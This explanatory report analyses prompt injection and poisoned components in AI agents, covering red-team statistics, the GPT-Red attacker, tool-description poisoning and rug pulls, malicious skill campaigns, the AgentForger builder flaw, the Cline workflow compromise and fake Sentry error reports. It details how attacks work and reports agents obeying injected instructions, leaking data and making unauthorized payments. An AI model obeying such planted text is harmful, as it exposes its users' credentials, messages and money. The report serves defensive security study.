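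These browser figures are for the model with no safeguards and with all safeguards. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, always runs the probes, so no customer gets the bare model, but customers without auto mode don't get the full protection. For Opus 5, their rate presumably lies between 0% and 3.70%. Anthropic says its attackers refine their attacks against the model, so it's unclear how well auto mode would resist an attacker who had adapted to it specifically. EchoLeak's designers got past Microsoft's classifier by wording their attack to avoid detection.

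### What zero successes can establish

With auto mode on, Opus 5 withstood all 1,290 attempts in the browser test, ten in each of 129 scenarios. This doesn't mean that the true success rate is zero. A statistician would ask how high the rate could be before a result of zero became implausible. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% limit of:

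p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

If all 1,290 attempts are independent, the limit is about 0.23%. But the ten attempts at each scenario may not be independent, because a model that recognizes one version of an attack will probably recognize a close variant. In the extreme case, where all ten attempts at a scenario succeed or fail together, the test contains only 129 independent trials and the limit is 2.3%.

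A test with 0 successes in 720 runs over 72 scenarios puts the upper limit on the success rate near 0.4% if all the runs are independent, but at about 4% if only the scenarios are. The gap between these limits is large whenever testers repeat a few scenarios many times. In Anthropic's other results, successes were concentrated in some scenarios, which suggests that the 4% limit is closer to the truth.

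Both limits also hold only if future attacks resemble the tested ones. A new kind of attack wasn't in the sample, so a researcher using one could succeed in most of a handful of runs against a product that had just passed 720 runs, and both results could be correct.

### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can also use adaptive attacks to train a model. Human testers are good at finding weaknesses, but they work too slowly to supply the large and varied collection of attacks that training requires. OpenAI built GPT-Red to automate the work. It trained the attacker by self-play reinforcement learning, in which models compete and learn from rewards for good results. As OpenAI describes it, the process works roughly as follows:

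1. OpenAI sets up a scenario and specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. It also defines what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, and a second model, the defender, tries to carry out its original task with the injection in its context.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a valid failure. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the task.
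4. Training adjusts both sides. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, and GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied ones.

Without the reward for completing the task, a defender could do well by refusing to act on anything it read, which would make it safe but useless. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect the models' general abilities or make them refuse legitimate requests more often.

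After GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it. To test whether GPT-Red also worked in unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI had it attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in a copy of a public injection contest. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

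GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new family, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override instructions from the model's developer. Dana isn't attacking her own assistant, so the rate for indirect injections matters more to her. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content.

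OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that the share of GPT-Red's indirect attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Not every model of that generation improved as much. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol, which imply a failure rate of 2.87%. That is about 14 times Astra's rate, if the October test was comparable.

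OpenAI trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red for some of the attacks in these tests. The models could be learning to resist injection in general or only GPT-Red's style of attack. Distinguishing the two requires attacks from another source.

### Tests with outside attacks

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers, it has turned the results into a benchmark. The attacks try to cause serious harm, such as stealing data, destroying it or making unauthorized payments. For its Opus 5 report, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models, drawn from 28 scenarios.

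A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 5.5%. Anthropic measured higher rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, so one attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 against Opus 5. Two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family had rates of 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts.

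These results cast doubt on how well the first round of GPT-Red training generalized. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, almost the same as the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.3, so GPT-5.5 wasn't an untrained baseline. Still, Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier on the company's hardest direct-injection test, and these results show no similar improvement.

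GPT-6 Astra resisted outside attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks from two of Gray Swan's competitions and measured an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. This is good evidence that the newer training helps against attacks other than GPT-Red's own, although OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the improvement.

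Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's test and Opus 5's 2.0% in Anthropic's aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was in both, scored 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Comparing each model with Sol in the same test is a little fairer. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third, so Opus 5 probably did better on attacks of this type. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

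Another test in OpenAI's report shows how much a model's score can depend on the scenario. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task without internet access and let it find a simulated message board, where posts that seemed to come from other agents told it to disclose private information, promise favors or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's attacks, engaged with the board in 84% of the runs and followed its instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so 52% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

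Outside researchers usually test only whether they can find any attack that works, as LayerX and the University of Washington did with AI browsers. They can find one even when the success rate is a few percent, because they can keep revising an attack until it succeeds once.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra therefore describe the state of the art in the summer of 2026, and a new release does not necessarily improve on the last in every setting.

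### Harm without an attacker

Even if Dana's assistant resisted every injection, it could still make harmful mistakes of its own. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks that involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but could all be completed safely. Given a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended outcome in 8.0% of cases and Astra in 3.0%. Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the cases that tested for them and leaked data in 4.5%.

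These tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates should be lower in everyday work. Still, they suggest that once a model resists most injections, some users may benefit more from fewer ordinary errors than from further resistance to attacks.

### From a success rate to a user's exposure

A low success rate can still produce incidents when an agent reads a lot. Suppose a share q of the items it reads contain an injection, and each of these succeeds with probability p. Any given item then causes a compromise with probability qp and is harmless with probability 1 − qp. If the agent reads n items and they are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack is:

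1 − (1 − qp)^n

If Dana's assistant reads 100 messages a day, it will read 10,000 in 100 days. If one in a thousand is poisoned and 2% of those attacks succeed, the chance of at least one success is about 18%. These numbers are illustrative, but the risk can be considerable even when most poisoned messages fail.

A better model can greatly reduce the risk. With p at 0.2%, Dana's chance of being compromised falls to about 2%. However, if her employer gives the same assistant to 100 people who each receive as much mail as she does, n rises to a million and the chance that at least one of them is compromised is about 86%. An organization can cancel out a tenfold improvement in its models by letting agents read ten times as much.

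Dana's 18% chance also assumes that the attacks are independent. About ten of her 10,000 messages would be poisoned. If all ten were copies of the same email, and her assistant either always or never fell for that email, her chance would be close to 2%. But her employer could have many assistants compromised at once, because an email that fools one would probably fool all 100. Anthropic makes this point about public web pages, where one hidden instruction can affect every agent that reads it.

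The formula describes background exposure, such as an agent's chance of encountering a widely sent attack. It is a poor guide if an attacker targets Dana specifically, because the attacker can then decide how many poisoned emails she receives. In that case, the success rate after repeated, adaptive attempts is the better measure.

### Attempts in the wild

q is the least certain quantity in the formula. The payment-seeking websites Zscaler found show that attackers plant injections outside the laboratory. Estimating q would also require knowing how many ordinary pages agents read for each hostile one, and agents don't visit pages at random.

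An attempted injection does not prove that anyone was harmed. For one of those websites to steal money, an agent with access to a payment method would have to visit it, follow its hidden instructions and complete the payment. Researchers have shown that each step is possible, but mostly on their own accounts or with the owner's permission.

Cost figures don't show how often injections succeed either. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, but even if that is right, it covers only attempts that led to a breach. Victims may also never discover a successful injection, particularly if the agent returns a normal-looking answer, as it did in Lan and colleagues' experiment. The number of known victims is therefore a lower limit on the actual number.

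## Poisoned skills, tools and shared workflows

An attacker who writes part of an agent's workflow has an easier job than one who sends an injected email, because the email's instructions have to compete with the user's request and the model's training against obeying strangers. Suppose Dana installs someone else's skill for formatting contracts. Her assistant is supposed to follow the skill's instructions because she chose it. The Hacker News (2026) writes that agents give a skill roughly the same authority as a user's prompt. By installing the skill, Dana has arguably added its author to the sources that Siu and colleagues call authenticated. A harmful instruction in the skill would then not be an injection under their definition, although the resulting action still wouldn't serve her request.

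A poisoned component also lasts longer than a hostile email. If Dana's morning mail run uses the skill, the agent can load it every day until someone removes it. Any code in the component can do harm without a successful prompt injection, so the low injection rates that Anthropic and OpenAI report are weak evidence about the risk from poisoned components.

Much of the danger comes from supply-chain attacks, which also affect ordinary software. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with a component that victims then install themselves. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and concluded that most were attacks of this kind. The main difference from attacks on ordinary software is that the harmful part can now be plain English.

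### Tool descriptions

An MCP server supplies the names and descriptions of its own tools, and the model relies on them to decide which tool to call. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that the description is free text and that the protocol doesn't check it.

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. Willison gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers but also accepts a "sidenote". The description includes instructions to read a private file and copy its contents into the sidenote, which the tool then sends to the attacker. The user sees what looks like a calculator, and perhaps its description when approving it. The model has the full description in its context even if it never calls the tool, so the harmful text can affect anything the agent does from then on.

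Merely connecting to a malicious server can compromise a user's computer. Shen and colleagues cite a flaw in mcp-remote, a program for connecting agents to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer while the login was still being set up.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an attacker can get harmful text past the approval step. The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate MCP server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to a second server that they controlled. The second server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The tool's description was a single harmless line, and the user approved the tool.

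The second time the server started, it supplied a different description, which contained instructions for the agent to send any outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's number instead, along with the user's message history. The description falsely identified the number as a technical relay. The agent complied without needing to call the fact-of-the-day tool. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent the attack because the messages left through the legitimate WhatsApp server.

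The approval didn't help because it applied to the tool, and the user's software didn't notify them when the tool's description later changed. Security researchers call such a change a "rug pull". The user also had to confirm each tool call, but the call was to WhatsApp's own send function, which they had good reason to trust. The dialog showed a phone number instead of a contact's name, and the message looked like a short greeting because most of it was out of view to the right. Sandboxing the attacker's server wouldn't have stopped the theft either, because the attack only needed the server's text to reach the model.

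In a second experiment, the researchers removed the malicious server and put similar instructions in a WhatsApp message to the user. The agent leaked the user's contacts, but this attack was slightly harder and the researchers had to adapt the text to make it work. They suggest that models may give tool descriptions more weight than tool results, partly because of how developers train them, but one comparison on models from early 2025 can't establish this. Invariant Labs also gives no success rate for either attack, so it's unclear how often they would work now.

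### Skills with bundled scripts

Someone who installs a skill from a public marketplace usually sees a name, a short description, an install count and perhaps a security scan result. The agent can read the skill's files, but to save space in its context, it opens the main file only when a task calls for the skill, and other files only when the main file refers to them. Harmful instructions can therefore sit in a file that neither the user nor the agent opens until weeks after installation. A bundled script can also run during installation.

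Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a campaign that exploited this arrangement in July 2026. On July 2 the attacker copied the repository of an AI tool called Paperclip under a nearly identical name. By July 5 the copied skills, with files still identical to the originals, were collecting installs on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel.

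On July 11 the attacker added a harmful setup guide in seven places in the repository. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and they referred the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed to be installed or started. The guide presented a download from the attacker's server as part of the supported setup. An agent that followed it ran a program that searched the computer for credentials, checking 127 locations on Mac or Linux. The targets included server login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens for code repositories. The attacker wanted machines like Dana's laptop, with its signed-in accounts.

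By August 2 the marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills, but Zenity Labs does not know how many people the campaign affected. The total combines several skills that referred to one another and includes copies installed before July 11. Installing a skill also didn't necessarily lead to theft, because something still had to trigger the download.

The same attacker published two infected packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Other researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within one, while the skills stayed available for three weeks and appeared on the marketplace's trending list. Two packages are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that skill marketplaces lacked the monitoring that older registries have built up. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns the code-hosting site GitHub, removed the skills within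 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had already installed them had to delete their copies by hand.

A campaign called TrojanPony was still active in late November. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR found 487 public repositories containing the attacker's files. Most held copies of fake "improved" versions of popular skills, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to alter them. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), adds that the fake skills kept the functions of the originals, so users had little reason to suspect them.

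Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026) reports an early audit of ClawHub that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%). Larger studies found much lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 (0.16%), and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 skills with concealed malicious functions among 134,934 (0.06%).

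These results are compatible. A single campaign had uploaded 335 of the 341 skills in the early audit, which inflated the share of malicious skills on a marketplace that was still small. The larger studies covered more skills and counted only cases that people had reviewed or that had shown harmful behavior. Their totals are lower limits, because skills that the first automated scan missed were not examined further. The share of listings is also a poor guide to a user's risk, because a handful of malicious skills near the top of a trending list can reach more people than thousands that hardly anyone installs.

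A few attackers publish most of the malicious skills, which should make the skills easier to remove. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, one actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity, and the marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. But attackers also republish the same skill under new names or authors, according to *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub.

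How much an installed skill can do depends on what the agent can access. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that installation results in "complete control over the agent's identity" because nothing separates a skill from the agent's own authority. That description fits an agent like OpenClaw, which can access everything its user can. It is too strong for an agent whose software restricts file and network access, although a malicious skill can still use whatever access remains or run up the user's bill.

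### Project configuration files

Coding agents look for standing instructions in the project they are working on, often in a text file called AGENTS.md. A team might use this file to explain how to run its tests or which folders to leave alone. The agent reads it at the start of a session and treats it as guidance from the project's owners. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that such a file led agents to run malware.

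The user may not notice that there is anything to approve. When Dana downloads an unfamiliar project, she sees a folder of code. Some agents ask whether she trusts the folder, but the question covers everything in it, and she may answer before opening any of the files. In her own team's repository, an outsider could propose a useful code change that also edits one line of AGENTS.md. If a colleague accepts it, every agent that later works on the project will load the new instruction. A hijacked agent could make the same edit.

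A project can also contain its own skills. One of the seven harmful setup guides in the fake Paperclip repository was in a folder that Anthropic's Claude Code uses for project skills, so a developer who downloaded the repository could have received the guide without visiting the marketplace.

Some configuration files define hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at fixed points, such as the start of a session. *MalSkillBench* describes a malicious skill that used hooks to keep itself running. A hook is more dangerous than a written instruction because the software runs it directly, so even a model that is good at spotting suspicious text has no chance to refuse.

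### Shared agents and templates

Companies also let employees build and share agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents for repeated tasks that employees can share with colleagues and run on a schedule. A colleague who opens a shared agent may see little more than its name and purpose, while the model receives all the instructions its builder wrote. Harmful instructions can do damage the first time the agent runs.

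Where an agent runs determines whose permissions it uses. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that an agent in ChatGPT can use the app connections of the person running it. In Slack, it generally uses connections that belong to the agent or that its builder set up, because Slack can't pause a run for a login. A poisoned shared agent could therefore act with Dana's permissions if she ran it in ChatGPT. In Slack, the builder may be exposed instead, since colleagues could ask the agent for things only the builder is allowed to see.

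Zenity Labs found a flaw, which it named AgentForger, that let an attacker make victims create a harmful agent in their own accounts. Employees normally build a workspace agent by talking to OpenAI's agent builder. They choose a template, connect apps, decide which actions need approval, and publish the agent. But the builder's web page also accepted a template and instructions in its URL, and it submitted the instructions as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could therefore put a whole agent design into a link to the real ChatGPT site.

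The victim had to be logged in, have access to workspace agents, and have connected at least one app, such as Outlook or Slack, in the past. After one click on the link, the builder did the following without further input:

1. It created an agent from a "chief of staff" template and attached the apps the victim had already connected. No new consent screen appeared, because the victim had authorized those apps earlier.
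2. It changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
3. It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
4. It started a preview, which ran the agent on the victim's real accounts.

From then on, the agent checked the victim's inbox for messages from the attacker and carried out the tasks in them. In Zenity Labs' demonstration, it mapped the organization, emailed the researchers a password it had found in Slack, and used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a phishing message.

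Zenity Labs reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 4, 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on June 8. Zenity made it public on July 23. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI removed the part of the address that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence that attackers had found or used the flaw.

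Removing the address parameter stops anyone from starting the builder through a link. But Zenity Labs also blames the design choice to let the text that describes an agent turn off the approvals meant to restrain it. The fix as reported doesn't change that, so if an attacker found another way to put text into the builder, the approvals might again offer no protection.

Attackers can exploit a platform's reputation without compromising an agent. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a custom chatbot on the genuine ChatGPT site that sent visitors to a fake security check, which tricked them into running malware themselves.

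### Review, signing and pinning

Users and companies have three main checks on components from outside. They can review a component before using it, by reading it or running a scanner. They can require a digital signature, which shows who issued the component and that nobody has altered it since. They can also pin the component, fixing its exact version so that any change requires a new decision. The table shows what each check can do at each entry point when people apply it properly.

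| Entry point | Review | Signing | Pinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Finds harmful text that is present at approval | Exposes an impostor, but not a dishonest owner | Blocks a changed description, but not changed behavior on the server |
| Skill | Finds harm inside the package, but not on pages it links to | Exposes a look-alike if the user knows the real publisher | Blocks later changes to the package, but not to linked pages |
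| Configuration file | Finds harmful edits if the team reads the file as carefully as code | Blocks edits by anyone without an approved key | Keeps the old text until someone accepts an update |
| Shared agent or template | Finds harmful instructions if someone other than the builder checks them | Doesn't help if the attacker acts through a real employee's account | Blocks later edits, but not an agent that was harmful from the start |

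Skills are often reviewed by automated scanners, which catch malicious skills but disagree widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that marketplaces' own scans marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Differences between the marketplaces may explain part of this variation. Still, a user can't do much with a warning that applies to nearly half the skills in a marketplace.

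Scanners also miss many malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries, including 262 in the three registries that claimed to have security checks. One TrojanPony skill was still on skills.sh in late November, having passed three audits. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past every scanner it tried, and explains that an attacker can keep revising a skill until it passes. Like filters for injected text, scanners also have trouble distinguishing a legitimate action from an attack that looks the same. For example, Trail of Bits found a script in Anthropic's official Office skills that looked highly suspicious but had an innocent purpose.

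The Hacker News describes an experiment in which the company AIR published a skill for building web pages that sent the agent to an outside website for setup instructions. The website was harmless at first, and the skill passed the scanners. AIR then changed the website's instructions so that agents would download and run a script, which only emailed AIR the user's address. The skill itself never changed, so neither reading its package carefully nor pinning its version would have protected users.

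AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody else has confirmed that number, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The weakness is still real, and Anthropic's documentation also warns against it, saying that skills that fetch outside pages are risky for this reason. A harmless workflow that reads hostile messages has a similar weakness, and checking the workflow's components won't remove it.

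Signing tool lists would help most against impersonation. Shen and colleagues recommend it because MCP does not require servers to prove their identity cryptographically. With signatures, a client could reject a server that pretended to be the WhatsApp server. Signing would not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, because the researchers owned the server that changed its description and could have signed both versions.

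A valid signature can also come from a compromised project. Trend Micro describes an attack on the Python package elementary-data in which the attacker triggered the project's own release system, which built the malicious version and signed it like any other release. The TrojanPony skills instead included a genuine, correctly signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, and the updater loaded the attacker's code.

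Pinning is a direct defense against a rug pull. Shen and colleagues recommend content-addressed packaging, which calculates a component's identifier from its contents, so changing even one word produces a different identifier. If the client in Invariant Labs' demonstration had stored such an identifier for the approved description, it could have detected the change on the second launch and asked the user for approval again. The user would still have had to read the new text and recognize the danger.

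Pinning a skill helps only if the pinned version is clean. The fake Paperclip skills still had clean instructions on July 8, but anyone who pinned them on July 12 would have kept the harmful ones. Pinning also holds back security fixes until somebody approves them, so a team that never updates avoids harmful changes but misses those fixes.

Trail of Bits advises organizations to avoid public marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings and instead use a curated collection with pinned versions and control over who can add or update a skill. Dana's employer could keep a short list of approved skills and name one person to read every change. That is much more work than installing popular skills, but it would probably have kept out the Paperclip skills, because the reviewer would have had to approve an unfamiliar publisher first.

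None of these controls would have stopped AgentForger. The victim clicked a link to the real ChatGPT site, and the agent used OpenAI's own template and apps that the victim had already approved, so there was no outside package to review, no signature to check and no earlier version to pin. A confirmation step would have been more useful if the victim had to complete it before the agent went live and no instruction to the builder could turn it off.

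## Unattended workflows that outsiders can trigger

A workflow can put its owner at risk even if nobody has tampered with it. Many teams want an agent to respond as soon as a customer reports a problem, an application crashes or an email arrives. For example, if Dana's assistant investigates every new problem report on her team's repository, any customer can start a run, even at three in the morning.

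### Four conditions

An open trigger does little harm by itself. If the assistant can only sort reports into categories, a hostile report just gets the wrong label. The trigger becomes dangerous when the agent also has stored credentials, can run commands, and works unsupervised. An attacker can then try to steal the credentials, using their own program instead of the agent's limited tools, and nobody is there to stop an odd command before it runs.

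Cline, which makes a coding agent, published its *Post-mortem* (2026) after an attack on its own project. The post-mortem describes such a setup as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". This overstates how reliably injections work, but it is a sensible assumption for a designer, because an attacker whose first report fails can usually open dozens more.

Build pipelines, which are sets of automated jobs that test, package and publish software, often meet all four conditions. GitHub's service for running these jobs, GitHub Actions, runs them on temporary machines, often in response to events such as a new issue (GitHub's term for a problem report or request). Projects store credentials in GitHub Actions so that the jobs can publish new versions unattended.

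Attackers were exploiting open triggers in pipelines before those pipelines contained language models. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes an attack on a test repository at the software company New Relic. A workflow there pasted the branch name from a proposed change into a shell command, and the attacker chose a name that the shell would run. Passing the name as data would have prevented this, as it prevents SQL injection.

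Attackers can also automate the search for workflows that outsiders can trigger. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) documents a campaign on February 27 and 28, 2026, in which an attacker used OpenClaw to find and exploit such workflows across several important repositories. On March 2, Robinson warned open-source projects in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (2026) that such attacks were under way.

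### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue on the project's repository and wrote a first response. They let anyone with a GitHub account start it and gave Claude a shell and tools for editing files. The workflow copied the issue's title straight into the prompt.

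The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it to Cline on January 1 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email (Khan, 2026, *Clinejection*). He tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, but received only an automatic ticket number.

Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of the repository. On January 28 (UTC), an account called "glthub-actions", with an L in place of the first "i", opened issue 8904 on the real repository. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive. Its title closely followed Khan's tests, with a mention of a performance problem and then an instruction for Claude to install a helper tool before using GitHub's commands. Five minutes after opening the issue, the attacker closed it and changed the title to "user error".

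The helper tool's address led to the attacker's copy of Cline's repository but appeared to be in the original, because GitHub lets users reach changes made in a copy through the original's address. A software package can contain a script that runs automatically during installation, so Claude would have had no chance to inspect the script before it ran. In Khan's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package on every attempt.

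The triage job held little worth stealing. It had a key for Anthropic's models and a GitHub token that could edit issues and read the code but not change it. The credentials for publishing Cline belonged to another workflow, which released a test version every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. Willison (2026) notes that this separation should have limited the damage, but the two workflows shared a cache.

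A build cache stores downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them. On GitHub, any workflow running on a project's main branch can read and add to the cache, even if its author never set up caching. Workflows can't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. Since November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entries, and save altered packages under the same names. The next nightly run would load them and execute the attacker's code with access to the release credentials.

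Between January 31 and February 3, several nightly runs failed in a way typical of Cacheract, a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache poisoning. The credentials in those runs could publish the regular version of Cline as well as the nightly one. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's editor extension, tie each token to a publisher, and Cline published both versions under one identity. The package registry npm ties each token to a package, and Cline used one package for both versions of its command-line tool.

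Khan published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and OpenVSX, and Khan told Cline. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked everything. According to Cline, its staff had checked an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

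On February 17 at 11:26 UTC, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, partly because it came from a user account instead of the project's usual automated pipeline. Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the bad one. By then, users and automated systems had downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times.

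### Where the accounts differ

Some summaries count those downloads as victims. LWN (2026), for instance, introduces the case as 4,000 installations, although the text it quotes refers to downloads. A download count can include downloads by security scanners and repeated automated builds, so fewer people probably ended up with OpenClaw.

Sources also differ on the date of the attack. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The unauthorized release appeared then, but the injected issue dates from 12 days before the disclosure, so Khan's article can't have given the attacker the idea. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the public test copy, so testing in private, or a quick response from Cline, might have prevented the attack.

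SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Cline describes only what an attacker "could" have done with the cache, and Bargury could not recover the scripts the attacker had hosted. Still, the attacker very likely stole the token through the cache, because that explains the injected issue, the failed nightly runs three days later and the anonymous sender's claim to have working credentials.

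Cline and StepSecurity also disagree about the harm. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that no user received malicious code. Likhith considers it dangerous to install on someone's machine because it can run commands and read stored credentials. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter making a point, which would fit the choice of a harmless program. The attacker could just as easily have used the same token to deliver the credential-stealing software from the Paperclip campaign.

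### Fake error reports

In June 2026, the security company Tenet Security described "agentjacking", an attack that starts with a crash report (*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, 2026). Its example uses Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. If Dana's team used Sentry on its website, every visitor's browser would report crashes to Sentry. The browser needs a key to do this, so the page's code includes one that anyone can copy. The key lets anyone who has it send reports but not read them. TechSpective (2026) notes that Cloudflare and Datadog also accept reports through public keys.

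An attacker can use the key to send Sentry a fake error. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) explains that the attacker controls the error message and the names of the error's context fields. By adding formatting to this text, the attacker can create a section headed "Resolution" that looks like Sentry's own advice and contains a command to run.

The false advice has no effect until a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent retrieves them through Sentry's MCP server, and the false advice arrives in the same format as genuine advice. The agent has reason to act on it because the developer connected Sentry and asked for the fixes, and running a diagnostic program is a normal step in debugging. The agent also can't check whether the crash ever happened. In Siu and colleagues' terms, the system has authenticated Sentry, but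 the instruction came from a stranger.

The researchers tested the attack with a harmless package of their own. Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026) reports that agents at more than 100 organizations ran it, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. The attack worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on developers' computers and in automated cloud pipelines, where no developer needs to be present. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't stop it.

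Tenet Security reports an 85% success rate for the attack. Muncaster applies this figure to the most popular agents together, while the news site Forkast says it was measured against Claude Code. Either way, it is far higher than the per-attempt rates in Anthropic's coding tests. The fake resolution may work so well because it looks like part of the job the developer requested. According to Propelex's *Every Step Was Authorized* (2026), the attack failed only when an agent asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command.

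The researchers also found 2,388 organizations with usable public keys, but this doesn't show how many have vulnerable agents, because a website needs a key to report crashes whether or not its developers use AI. Tenet Security also has a commercial interest in the finding. It launched a product for securing agents on June 17, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that it remains unclear whether any criminal has used the technique.

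Tenet Security told Sentry about the problem on June 3. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry added a filter for the specific text used in the tests, which an attacker could avoid by using different words. It also recommended that customers put protective software between the service and the agent.

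Sentry is right that it can't verify a crash in a stranger's browser. But it controls what its MCP server sends to agents, so it could separate visitors' text from its own advice. That would make its advice harder to imitate, though perhaps not hard enough, since marking text as untrusted did not help in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

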